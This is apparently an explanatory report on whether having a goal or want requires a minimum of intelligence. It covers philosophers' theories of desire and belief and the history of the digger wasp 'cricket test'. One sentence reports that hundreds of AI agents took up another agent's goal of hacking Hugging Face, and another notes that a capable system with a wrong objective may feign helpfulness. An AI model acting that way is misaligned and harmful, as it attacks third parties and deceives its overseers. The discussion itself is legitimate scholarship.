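# Does having a goal require a minimum level of intelligence? Evidence from animals and consequences for artificial agents

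## What does it mean to have a goal, and what is being asked?

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside for her grubs to eat. She seems to have a goal. Yet if someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she may drag it back and inspect the burrow again, and in one famous trial this happened forty times. Such repetition makes the behaviour seem to have no goal at all, though Keijzer (2013) points out in *The Sphex story* that many wasps give up the routine after a few rounds.

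One thing she might lack is intelligence. Perhaps a creature has to be fairly clever before it can have goals or wants in the full sense. Opinions on this vary widely. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, puts at one end the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that beliefs and desires require language, which rules out every animal except humans. At the other end are biologists who credit plants with intelligence and single cells with knowledge of their surroundings. The ethologist David McFarland thought that not even human behaviour is really goal-directed.

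People who know the same facts about wasps and bacteria probably disagree this much because they use the word "goal" to mean several things. *When we speak about entities 'wanting' things, or having 'goal-directed behaviour'* offers a reason why nobody has sorted out these meanings: the people who study one kind of system closely enough to see the differences talk mostly to other specialists in that system, and have little use for a vocabulary that covers other kinds.

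### Three senses of "goal"

In the weakest sense, a goal is a *regulated end state*, a condition that a system's behaviour keeps restoring or approaching, whether or not anything in the system represents it. A household thermostat has a goal in this sense. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* describes one whose switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. The room stays close to 68, and we can fully explain why without mentioning 68 as an aim.

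In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers hoped to build a general theory of purpose on this sense. Ernest Nagel, whose account Okasha reviews, identified two marks of a goal-directed system. It can reach the end state by different routes and from different starting points, and it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. The human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent in this way. But a marble in a bowl also seems to qualify, because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and returns there if nudged. Nagel added a requirement to exclude the marble, but Okasha doubts that this or any later repair has worked. Behaviour alone also does not settle which of several end results is *the* goal, or what a salmon is heading for when the stream it hatched in has dried up. The weakest sense therefore has unclear boundaries,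 and on its loosest reading even a marble has a goal, so having a goal requires no intelligence.

A *represented goal* is an outcome that the system represents and uses to select its actions. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may store the position of its charging dock on a map and plan a path round a chair to get there. This definition makes the salmon less puzzling, because an inner record of the stream can steer the fish whether or not the stream still exists. Okasha favours something like this as the best hope for a single account of goal-directedness, and adds that the representation need not be conscious. In the simplest case, one inner state represents the goal, and the system compares it with current conditions and then changes those conditions. A digital thermostat that stores the number 68 and checks the room's temperature against it nearly fits this description, so representation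 by itself may not require much intelligence either.

The third sense is a *want*, or desire, which is a psychological state that combines with beliefs about means to produce action. The basic idea, as Bennett puts it, is that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Janet wants a yellow mango. She is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop, or ask a friend, depending on which she believes will get her one. If she learns that the fridge is empty, she changes her behaviour but still wants the mango.

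Not everyone distinguishes between the last two senses. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines a desire as a representation of a target state to be achieved, and by that definition the vacuum cleaner may already have one. The distinction is still useful because the claim that goals require intelligence is far more plausible for wants than for weaker senses of "goal".

Whether a thermostat has a goal depends on what "goal" means. It certainly has a regulated end state, but whether it has a represented goal depends on the model. Bennett thinks that saying it wants the room to be warm is instructive but false. One simple mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so describing it in terms of wanting and thinking reveals no pattern that describing the switch leaves out. He would say the same of a chameleon if it turned out that a single link between the fly's position and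 the tongue's movement controlled every strike. An animal that gets its food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many different sights and smells, is different because one mechanism is unlikely to explain all of that. Bennett considers the difference one of degree, with many intermediate cases where talk of wanting is permissible but not very good.

Even if having a goal means wanting something, whether it requires intelligence depends on what wanting is. On the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring it about. This theory is too broad, because it would count a woman with a stutter as desiring to stutter. The usual repair is to require a disposition to do whatever the organism *believes* will bring the thing about, which makes some capacity for belief a condition of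 wanting. On pleasure-based theories, to want something is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming to be so. A thermostat then fails to want anything because it has no feelings, and a dim creature with feelings is better placed to want things than a brilliant one without them. Another theory holds that to desire something is to believe it good. Rats are a problem for this theory, since they appear to want to get away from cats but do not appear to think of anything as good. Timothy Schroeder's theory identifies desiring a thing with using representations of it to drive reward-based learning, so a creature that could neither move nor feel might have desires, provided it could represent and learn. These theories differ on whether wanting requires intelligence or some other capacity, and on how much of it is needed.

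This report also sets aside a use of "goal" that is common in evolutionary biology. Biologists often write as if an organism were pursuing whatever natural selection has shaped it to achieve. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may explain this by writing that the workers want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha says bluntly that the bee does not literally want anything. The explanation describes the behaviour's function, which can differ even from an end state that the behaviour regulates. For example, freshwater plankton move up and down each day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant, but the benefit is probably that predators find them less often. Similarly, a wasp's inspection of her burrow can be good for her young without her having any aim concerning them.

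### Intelligence, and why the question is partly conceptual

Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. The wording follows *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which deliberately leaves out the quality of the ends. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. His preferences may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and so highly intelligent in this sense.

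A definition of intelligence in terms of means and ends already includes the idea of a goal. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what the many existing definitions have in common and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus. If this definition is right, intelligence and goals are connected by definition, before we consider any evidence from animals about whether goals require intelligence.

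*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which turns the same definition into mathematics, nevertheless concedes that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense with no objective at all, though its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. To make intelligence observable, the formal version adds a reward signal. In each cycle the environment sends the agent an observation and a number, and the agent's success is V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), the expected sum of those numbers. The "goal" is to make V large. The environment determines what earns reward, and the agent does not have to know or care about this.

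The same work gives the example of a small game. Each round, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so no agent can do better on average than one that always guesses "one". That agent could consist of a single fixed instruction, which represents no outcome and wants nothing. If the coins are heavily biased, it loses to an agent that keeps count and adjusts, which is why the definition requires a *range* of environments. But success at a goal that somebody else has written into the scoring does not prove that the agent has a goal of its own.

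Having a goal also doesn't guarantee success, since a hopeless chess player can want to win. The definitions settle only a fairly limited part of the question. The claim that even a regulated end state needs some intelligence is trivially true if intelligence is any success at reaching an end, because a thermostat then has a little, but false if intelligence is skill at prediction and planning, because a thermostat has none. Wanting requires a little intelligence by definition, since a want works through beliefs about means. Evidence could decide how much intelligence it requires, and whether particular animals or machines have it.

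### Three claims about a minimum

The *threshold claim* is that nothing below some level of intelligence can have a goal or want, in a specified sense of those words. People confuse it with two related claims, and what would count as evidence depends on which of the three is meant.

Taken strictly, the claim is that an agent needs a minimum level of intelligence to have any goal at all. Bostrom allows for this possibility. He says that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A sentence describing world peace, stored on a disk that nothing ever reads, does not give any agent that goal.

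A more modest version of the claim is that some particular goals require a minimum level of intelligence. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because they would take too much memory. *General purpose intelligence* gives extreme examples: a goal that needs five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent five years to check each time. No agent could work with such a goal on any reasonable scale. This point is hard to dispute, but it does not establish a minimum for goals in general. A bacterium may be too simple to aim at the survival of the French language and still be able to aim at more oxygen. Bostrom offers both points as caveats to his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal could go together with almost any degree of intelligence.

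The remaining variant is that more intelligence brings more goals, or goals that the system holds to more steadily. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues something similar about AI. To do well on a long and difficult task, a system has to keep pursuing its target despite repeated obstacles, and from the outside that looks like wanting. The argument also allows that the system need not want the thing its training rewarded. Humans, for example, want good meals and admiring friends, and in the ancestral environment those wants led to reproductive success without anyone having to want reproductive success itself.

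None of the three entails the others. Even bacteria could have goals, with no minimum intelligence required, while goals still become firmer as intelligence rises. There could also be a sharp minimum, for example somewhere below the rat's level of intelligence, above which more intelligence would not make a creature have goals to any greater degree than a rat does. A finding that more intelligent machines stick to their tasks better would be evidence about firmness, but almost none about whether the simplest machine has a goal, which has to be answered by studying simple systems closely.

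### What hangs on the answer

Saying that an animal has a goal can explain its behavior or mislead us about it, depending on whether the animal has one. Bennett observes that if a predator wants a rabbit, we can predict that it will go after the rabbit *somehow*, including by routes we have never seen it take. But if it is following a fixed routine, that prediction will fail as soon as circumstances change, and by explaining the behavior as wanting, we will have missed the mechanism that a biologist should be looking for.

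The question matters more in ethics, because on some views a creature's wants give it interests. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that humans are not the only creatures with interests. Many of the higher animals, Feinberg wrote, have "appetites, conative urges, and rudimentary purposes", and their welfare consists in satisfying these. So someone who holds money in trust for a dog is looking after the dog's interests, not just guarding a possession. Desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing generalise this idea by holding that a life goes well to the extent that the creature living it gets what it wants.

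If such a theory is combined with a lenient view of wanting, many more beings have interests. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that on some popular theories even a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, could count as having beliefs. They argue that the case is stronger for agents that use a language model to plan from a written record of their aims and observations. A stricter view would count only some wants as a source of interests. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from being merely disposed to pursue it. On one reading that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider, attraction requires that the disposition come from reasoning towards an aim, which rules out rote habit. Having interests of this kind would then require a minimum of intelligence, and a great deal would depend morally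 on the difference between habit and planning.

For artificial agents, the concern is mostly prediction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on the goal. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal they got from another AI agent, which was to hack the site Hugging Face. This makes it harder to defend the old view that software has no goals and that the goal belongs to the human operator. List argues that describing many AI systems in terms of their goals captures what a description of the algorithm misses. He also reports the objection that a language model whose answers change with the wording of a question may have no stable inner states to describe in this way.

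Observing whether a system succeeds is not enough to establish whether it has a goal or what that goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with the wrong objective may behave helpfully because helpfulness serves that objective. According to *Math for AI safety*, there is still no definition of "goal" precise enough to let anyone measure one in a machine. For now, researchers can measure how difficult a task a system completes about half the time, but this does not show whether the system was trying to do anything.

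## Why might wanting something require the ability to think?

The main argument for a minimum starts from the way wants explain behaviour. Janet's want for a mango sends her to the fridge only because she believes there is a mango in it. If wants always work through beliefs like this, then whatever a creature needs in order to have beliefs, it also needs in order to have wants. In steps, the argument is:

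1. A want explains an action only together with a belief about means, that is, about how to get the thing.
2. A state counts as such a belief only if it can be false, can concern things that are not present, and can change in the light of evidence.
3. Only a creature with considerable cognitive capacity has states like that.
4. So only a creature with considerable cognitive capacity has wants.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that wants are, by their nature, states that explain action. Most philosophers in this debate accept that, but Timothy Schroeder does not. The conclusion's implications depend on how much ability to think counts as "considerable". Donald Davidson thinks it requires language, while Peter Carruthers thinks a honeybee has enough.

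### Can a creature want something without believing anything?

An animal that climbs a tree may want food and think there is some at the top, or it may want to get warm and think there is a fire up there. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, observes that anyone can make up such pairs of desires and beliefs for any behaviour, and that the behaviour alone rules none of them out. Bennett's *Reading minds in behaviour* gives an even less plausible example, in which an animal screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead.

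We can avoid such nonsense by looking at what the animal senses. If it has had no sign of a fire, we should not say it believes there is one. Bennett adds that an animal's basic wants probably change slowly, or for reasons we can observe, such as a large meal. With both constraints, we can look for a set of wants and an account of what the animal tends to believe that together predict what it does, but we cannot settle the wants before considering the beliefs.

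Bennett thinks that wanting itself depends on thinking, and that this is more than a fact about how we find out what animals want. On his account, for an animal to have food as its goal is to be in a condition where it does whatever it thinks will get food. He admits that this is vastly too simple. But if it is roughly right, a creature that had no thoughts about how to get things would have no wants, because wanting consists in being ready to act on such thoughts.

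Wants normally move us to act, make us pleased when we get what we want, and make certain outcomes work as rewards. In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder (2004) argues that only the connection with reward is essential. By a reward, he means an event that drives a particular kind of learning, in which whatever the brain did just beforehand becomes more likely in similar circumstances. In mammals, midbrain cells signal rewards by releasing dopamine. On his view, to want sugar for its own sake is to have a brain that treats getting sugar as a reward when it represents this as happening. Going after sugar is a normal effect of the want, as coughing is of a cold, but a creature could want sugar without going after it.

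If Schroeder is right, a creature can want something without having any beliefs about how to get it, and the argument fails. The creature must still represent outcomes and learn from them, so wanting requires some cognition even on this theory. The theory would have difficulty with an animal that could no longer learn from rewards because of a brain injury, but still crossed its cage by whatever route was open to reach its food. Most people would probably say that the animal wanted the food. If it did, action matters more to wanting than Schroeder allows, and wanting may again require beliefs about means.

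### Does a believer have to know that it might be wrong?

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog does not notice, and it stands with its paws on the oak, barking into the branches. It seems to believe, falsely, that the cat is in the oak, though it cannot see the cat. It also obviously wants to catch the cat.

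Davidson (1982), in *Rational Animals*, asks exactly what a dog believes when it seems to believe that a cat is in an oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree nearby, does the dog believe that the cat is in the oldest tree? A person could believe one without the other, and we could find out by asking, but the question barely makes sense for a dog. It is not even clear that the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, which would seem to require many further beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and burn. Davidson concedes that there is no fixed list of these beliefs, and that such considerations suggest only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language.

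Davidson argues in two steps for the stronger conclusion, that a creature without language can have no beliefs. To have any belief, a creature must have the concept of belief, and to have that concept it must have language. He supports the first step with an example of surprise. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket empties the pocket and finds nothing. A loud bang could startle him whatever he believed, but to be surprised he has to recognise that his earlier belief was false, and this is a belief about a belief. Davidson holds that any creature with a stock of beliefs must be open to surprises of this kind, so it needs the idea of a world that is a certain way regardless of what it believes. People who talk to each other have this idea, because they can disagree only if they are thinking about the same world. Davidson sees no other way to acquire it.

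Davidson puts the word "argument" in inverted commas and says that it can be challenged at several points. The weakest step is probably the one from changing one's mind to noticing that one has changed it. Suppose the dog sniffs the oak, finds no scent and trots over to the maple. Its belief has responded to evidence, but Davidson also requires the dog to realise that it had been wrong. Yet a belief can be false even if its owner has no concept of falsity, just as an animal's heart can fail even if the animal knows nothing about circulation.

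Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, finds that "concept of belief" could mean several things in Davidson's argument. In a robust sense, it means understanding beliefs as states of mind. In what Roskies calls a deflationary sense, it is closer to a grasp of objectivity. Evidence from child and animal psychology counts against the argument whichever meaning we choose, and the premises are all true only if the meaning changes partway through the argument.

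In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers objects that if only users of language have minds, and only creatures with minds matter morally, then human infants do not matter, and neither do people who have lost their language to aphasia. He also answers the question about the oldest tree in *On Being Simple Minded* (2004). We may be unable to put an animal's thought into English exactly as the animal thinks it, but some of Einstein's thoughts may have been beyond everyone else too, and nobody concludes that Einstein did not have them. We can still say of that oak that the dog thinks the cat is up it, and use experiments to learn how the dog classifies trees.

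Davidson accepts that we explain what dogs and even frogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, and that we have no practical alternative. But he argues that an explanation can work and still be false. Someone who knew nothing about engineering might explain the path of a heat-seeking missile by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. They would have some justification, but the desire belonged to the people who built the missile, and the missile has nothing like the range of behaviour we expect of a thinking creature. A dog comes much closer, which leaves open how wide the range must be.

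### How varied must the behaviour be?

Bennett gives the most precise answer. For him, a system genuinely wants something only if no single mechanical generalisation covers all its goal-seeking behaviour, a condition the thermostat fails. Suppose a fox sets off whenever it detects one particular smell. We can say what those occasions have in common without mentioning rabbits as a goal. But suppose it sets off when it sees a footprint one day, hears a rustle the next, and sees a pair of ears the day after. The only thing these occasions have in common is that each gives the fox evidence that something it can do will get it a rabbit.

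The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still be trying to catch them. Bennett replies that this depends on how many kinds of cue the creature responds to. If it makes the same kind of movement in response to many kinds of evidence, it seems to be pursuing a goal and meets his condition. If it responds to only one kind of stimulus, it does neither, whether or not anyone has discovered the mechanism, and Bennett says he would think worse of his theory if it credited such a creature with wants.

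An animal can therefore want things only if it contains many mechanisms. Descartes thought this was impossible for a purely physical system because a machine could never have enough separate parts to act in every situation as our reason makes us act. Bennett answers that reason must itself be a vast collection of particular mechanisms, and that these can share most of their matter. The need for many mechanisms sets a minimum level of complexity, but it sets a minimum level of intelligence only if those mechanisms make the animal good at predicting and planning.

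Some wants also require a greater ability to think than others. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it may want the others to be up a tree, or it may want them to believe that there is a leopard nearby. Bennett would accept the second, more sophisticated description only if no simpler one covered every occasion on which the monkey calls. Calls made when the others are already in the trees would not be enough, because the monkey might simply want them to stay there. By this standard, he thinks we will probably never be justified in saying that a nonhuman animal tried to make another believe something. This supports the modest claim that particular goals require a minimum level of intelligence.

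### Does a creature that wants things have to learn?

Varied behaviour might still be an accident. Bennett imagines a man who hates about forty cities, each for its own reason, and all of them happen to have the same system of local government. This does not help us predict whether he will hate another city with that system. Similarly, if an animal's many ways of getting food had come together by chance, we could call it a food-seeker, but we would have no reason to expect it to get food in a way we had not already seen.

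Bennett thinks either evolution or learning can supply the missing reason. He describes an imaginary animal that inherits many ways to get food, never drops one that has stopped working, and never picks up a new one. It takes in information about where food is and can change its mind about that, but not about which methods work. He would bet that no such animals exist. If they did, we could still explain their behavior by their goals, because natural selection would have favored those methods for the food they brought. So the requirement that beliefs be open to revision may be weaker than it looks.

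Fred Dretske takes a stricter view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Davidson had argued, against a view inspired by Wittgenstein, that a person's reasons can cause her actions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* recounts. Dretske wanted to know how the *content* of a reason could make a difference to what she does. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing doesn't help to break it. Similarly, a brain state might cause a movement even if what the state is about makes no difference.

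His solution is learning. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. At first, the light produces some state in the rat's brain that has no effect on its paws. Training connects this state, rather than another, to pressing because it occurs when the light is on. The state therefore causes the rat to press partly because of what it indicates. The desire is an inner condition, such as hunger, in which food works as a reward. Because pressing has led to food before, we can explain the rat's pressing by its desire for food.

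By contrast, a moth that dives when it hears a bat may have inherited the whole connection between the sound and the dive. Dretske argues that evolution explains why there are moths wired this way, but not why this particular moth is. Similarly, a school's policy of admitting only children who can read explains why all its pupils can read, but not how any one of them learned. Bennett requires only that knowing the goal would have allowed us to predict the behaviour, and natural selection can produce behaviour that is predictable in this way.

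Dretske's requirement may also be too weak. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan supposes that you train her to blink by smiling whenever she does. Her blinking then has a new biological purpose, to produce your smiles, but no thought of that purpose, even an unconscious one, makes her blink. She concludes that learning to respond to a stimulus does not in itself produce thought. The rat may press the bar much as Millikan blinks, and psychologists have designed experiments to tell whether it does.

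### Can something represent a goal without wanting it?

Millikan thinks that simple animals represent things. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, a shopper should change the contents of the bag, while someone taking inventory should correct the list. Wants are like shopping lists, and beliefs are like inventories. Millikan proposes that more primitive representations describe the world and direct action at the same time, and she names them after the pushmi-pullyu, Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal.

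When a hen finds food, she gives a call that brings her chicks running. The call describes, because it depends on there being food at that spot, and it also directs, because it gets the chicks to come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to running, without the chicks forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat, and working out what to do. The call can still go wrong, because it does the job that natural selection preserved it for only when there is food where the hen is calling. The argument counts the possibility of error as a mark of belief, but on this theory very little is needed for error to be possible.

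Representing absent things is more demanding than representing present ones. A nerve cell in a frog's eye fires when a fly passes, and Millikan is willing to count this as an extremely elementary representation of a fly at that time and place. But the frog cannot represent that there is no fly here, or that there was a fish on Tuesday. Millikan thinks an English sentence like "there's a fly here now" cannot capture what the firing means, because the sentence belongs to a system that can also express those other things.

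She lists three ways that human beliefs and desires differ from the dance a honeybee uses to show other bees where to find nectar. First, humans separate facts from directions about what to do, while the dance combines them. Second, because humans separate the two, they need practical inference to combine them before they can act. Third, the dance has no negation. If two bees indicate different places, neither contradicts the other, because there may be nectar in both. She suspects that many animals have inner representations more like the dance than like human thoughts.

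Millikan's view supports the argument about wants but undermines any similar argument about represented goals. A state that only directs is useless unless the creature can combine it with information about how things are, so a creature with real wants must be able to infer. A creature with a pushmi-pullyu state can represent where to go without being able to infer. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that this idea, combined with Millikan's biological theory of meaning, implies that *every* representation, including human beliefs, describes and directs at once. That would be a serious problem for her theory of meaning, but one could give up the theory and still think that the chicks run without inferring anything.

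Sterelny (2003), in *Thought in a Hostile World*, distinguishes between drives and preferences. A drive, such as thirst, responds to the state of the animal's own body and triggers one of a fairly small range of responses. The animal need not represent water as its target, since dryness can start the search and drinking can end it. A preference represents some state of the outside world as a target, and the animal can rank it against others. Sterelny argues that drives are good enough for an animal with few options, and that preferences become worth having as options increase.

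He also thinks that belief-like states may have evolved before preferences. Predators and prey hide and disguise themselves, so an animal needs sophisticated ways to track them, but nothing comparable interferes with its sense of its own thirst. If he is right, there could be animals that have beliefs and drives but no wants. The argument from belief to want would then set the minimum too low, because being able to believe things would not be enough for wanting.

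### Do honeybees have beliefs and wants?

Carruthers thinks that a honeybee has both beliefs and desires. His conditions are demanding, though they do not include language. Beliefs and desires must be distinct states made up of parts, and they must combine to produce action in a way that depends on those parts. In his example, a bee has found nectar 200 metres from the hive, at 30 degrees west of the sun. If it is at the hive and wants nectar, it should fly 200 metres at 30 degrees. If it is at the nectar and wants to go home, it should add 180 degrees and fly 200 metres at 210 degrees. The same information leads the bee in opposite directions, depending on where it is and what it wants.

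Some of the best evidence that bees can use locations flexibly comes from radar tracking. Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave the hive for a feeder, released them at random places some distance away, and tracked their flights. Each bee first flew in the direction that would have led from the hive to the feeder. It then circled for a while before flying straight to the hive, or straight to the feeder and then to the hive. Carruthers argues that to fly straight to the feeder from there, a bee has to work out a new direction from landmarks it knows, which takes something like a map.

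A sceptic could reply that the bee need not combine the goal with the location. The dance gives only distance and direction, and a watching bee learns what the dancer found by tasting what she brought back. Perhaps the taste of nectar just triggers a routine for flying wherever the dance indicates.

Against this, Carruthers cites the biologist Thomas Seeley's observations of bees whose feeding site had run out late in the day. The next morning, a few of them occasionally went back to check. The others waited in the hive and watched dances, but did not follow any to other places. When a dancer indicated nectar at their old site, they started flying there again. Carruthers takes this to show that the waiting bees remembered both what had been at the site and where it was, and updated that memory.

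Millikan allows that bees may have an inner map, but says that if a bee's *only* use for a mark showing nectar is to fly there and collect it, the mark is another pushmi-pullyu representation. The waiting bees seem to also use the mark to decide which dances to ignore. This makes it look more like a belief, but the stored location could still be an instruction that the bee doesn't act on until the right dance triggers it.

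The journey home is weaker evidence than it appears. Bees track their turns and distances as they fly, so a bee can head straight back from a place it has just discovered. It may be using that record rather than reversing a belief about nectar. Carruthers would answer that separate systems for scouting, returning, dancing and following dances would all need to do much the same calculations, and that this duplication would use too much energy. This argument from economy is reasonable, but it is not an observation of bees reasoning from one belief to two different journeys.

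He also mentions an experiment in which bees ignored dances for a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake, as if they had checked the location against a mental map and judged it implausible. Wray and colleagues later repeated the test and reported in *Honeybees Do Not Reject Dances for 'Implausible' Locations* (2008) that bees do not reject such dances, so the argument is safer without the lake experiment.

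Researchers also disagree about whether any of this amounts to having a mind. Calvo Garzón, in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, argues that if ants and bees have minds by Carruthers's standard, plants do too, and that this shows something is wrong with the standard. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, takes bees' systematic navigation as evidence that they have inner representations with reusable parts, rather like sentences. Requiring such parts is the most promising way to exclude plants. A plant may respond to many conditions at once, but Carruthers would need to see it use the same stored information for different purposes.

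The case that bees represent locations is strong, while the case that they have separate wants is more tentative. If Carruthers is right about both, the argument that wanting requires belief may still be sound, but it sets a minimum that an insect can meet.

Some of these philosophers name no species. In those cases the table gives the simplest creature that seems to meet their conditions.

| Author | What wanting requires | Simplest creature likely to qualify |
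|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Language and the concept of belief | A human who can talk |
| Bennett | One goal behind varied behaviour that no single mechanism explains, thanks to evolution or learning | An animal that seeks food on many kinds of evidence, with no sharp cut-off |
| Dretske | Learning through which a state's content comes to explain the movement | An animal that learns from rewards, such as a rat |
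| Sterelny | Preferences among represented outcomes, beyond bodily drives | An animal with many options to rank, perhaps some mammals |
| Schroeder | Representations of outcomes that drive reward-based learning | An animal that learns in this way, possibly a bee, even if it could not move |
| Carruthers | Separate, structured beliefs and desires that combine to produce action | A honeybee or a jumping spider |
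| Millikan | Purely directive states and the practical inference to use them | Humans, perhaps some other animals; a frog can represent things without this |

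## What did the digger wasp experiments find?

Carruthers credits honeybees with beliefs and wants, but in *On Being Simple Minded* he wrote that a digger wasp seems to have no conception of the overall goal of her nesting routine. Millikan similarly thought that the wasp does not seem to understand what her activity is for, so she cannot know when she has achieved it. Both had in mind an experiment that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879, which Keijzer, a philosopher who traced its history, calls the cricket test. Biologists have since tried it on at least five more species. Some wasps have broken the routine after three or four rounds, while others have kept it up for fifteen or twenty.

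### The routine and the test

Fabre mostly watched the yellow-winged Sphex, whose females nest close together but dig separate burrows. In a few hours, a female digs an entrance passage two or three inches long, which then bends down to an oval cell. She brings each paralysed cricket home, sometimes flying and sometimes walking astride it with one of its antennae in her jaws. At the burrow, she does four things:

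1. She puts the cricket down so that its antennae touch the entrance.
2. She goes down the burrow alone.
3. A few seconds later, her head reappears at the entrance.
4. She takes hold of the antennae and pulls the cricket down after her.

A female digger wasp puts about four crickets and an egg in each cell of her burrow. She usually makes three cells before she fills in the burrow and leaves it for good.

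In the cricket test, the experimenter moves the cricket while the wasp is underground. After dragging it back to the entrance, she could pull it straight in, because she has just been down. If she goes down alone again, the experimenter moves the cricket again. The test measures how many rounds it takes before she pulls the cricket straight in, if she ever does.

Fabre ran the famous forty-round trial, and the wasp went down into her burrow alone every time. He stopped because he ran out of patience, so nobody knows how long she would have gone on. All the other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent, and so was the next generation when he came back a year later.

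Fabre then tried a colony some distance away. After two or three rounds, a wasp there straddled her cricket, took it by the antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. At another site the next day, the wasps repeated the inspection every time he moved the cricket. Young wasps return to nest where their parents nested, so Fabre concluded that some families are cleverer than others. He may have been right, but something about the sites could also explain the difference, and he does not say how many wasps he tested at each.

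Later in the same book, Fabre reported that a second species, *Sphex albisecta*, repeated its routine just as the first had, and he described the wasps that broke the routine as a minority. Keijzer points out that Fabre gives no reason for treating them as the exception. Doing so did suit Fabre's view that instinct works perfectly in natural conditions but cannot cope with artificial ones created by an experimenter. He rejected evolution and thought that God had given each species its behaviour.

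### How the exceptions disappeared

George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, began studying solitary wasps because they admired Fabre's work, but they came to nearly the opposite conclusion. As Darwinists, they expected individuals to differ, and they saw differences in everything from the shape of the nest to the way a wasp stings her prey.

Researchers tried the cricket test on a single wasp of an American species, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, which hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, they moved her grasshopper five or six inches. Four times she carried it back and went down alone to inspect the burrow, but the fifth time she dragged it straight in. The next day, she dragged it straight in after the fourth move. On the last day, she went down alone seven times before she skipped the inspection. So she was able to skip the inspection, but she does not seem to have learned to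 do so, since it took the most moves on the last day.

By the early twentieth century, anyone who had read both Fabre and the Peckhams knew that some wasps break the routine. Later accounts left out the exceptions in two stages. In *The Science of Life* (1931), a large popular survey of biology, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described Fabre's forty rounds and compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels, each of which sets the next one going. They left out Fabre's second colony, but added in the same paragraph that the Peckhams' wasp was "not quite so automatic" and had eventually dragged her prey in.

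Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who had co-founded an aerospace company, also left that out of *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), his introduction to brain research for general readers. Keijzer infers that Wooldridge took the story from *The Science of Life*, which he lists among his references. Wooldridge's version mentions neither the Peckhams nor Fabre, and it presents what one wasp did forty times as what "the wasp" does. He thought computer scientists would find such behaviour familiar because it resembled a set of stored subroutines that certain inputs call up. Many of his readers knew more about computers than about insects, and without Fabre's name they would have had trouble checking the story.

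Daniel Dennett first quoted Wooldridge's passage in 1973. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. He thought of this as the opposite of what we feel ourselves to be. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the word to describe a common fear about free will, that we may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

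Later writers made stronger claims. One philosopher wrote that an experimenter can trick *all* Sphex wasps in this way, and another wrote that the wasps do not learn. These later writers all relied, directly or indirectly, on Wooldridge. The story is still taught. NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps presents Fabre's test as a classic experiment that clearly illustrates innate behaviour.

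### Later versions of the test

In the 1930s, researchers studying animal behaviour began to mark individual animals and experiment on them systematically in the wild. One of them, Gerard Baerends, worked with his future wife on a small wasp that hunts caterpillars. He published the results in *Fortpflanzungsverhalten und Orientierung der Grabwespe Ammophila campestris Jur* (1941). The species is now called *Ammophila pubescens*.

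Baerends could make a wasp repeat the digging and going inside up to twenty times by moving the caterpillar. Eventually the wasp skipped both steps, letting go of the caterpillar only long enough to turn round before she grabbed it again and pulled it in.

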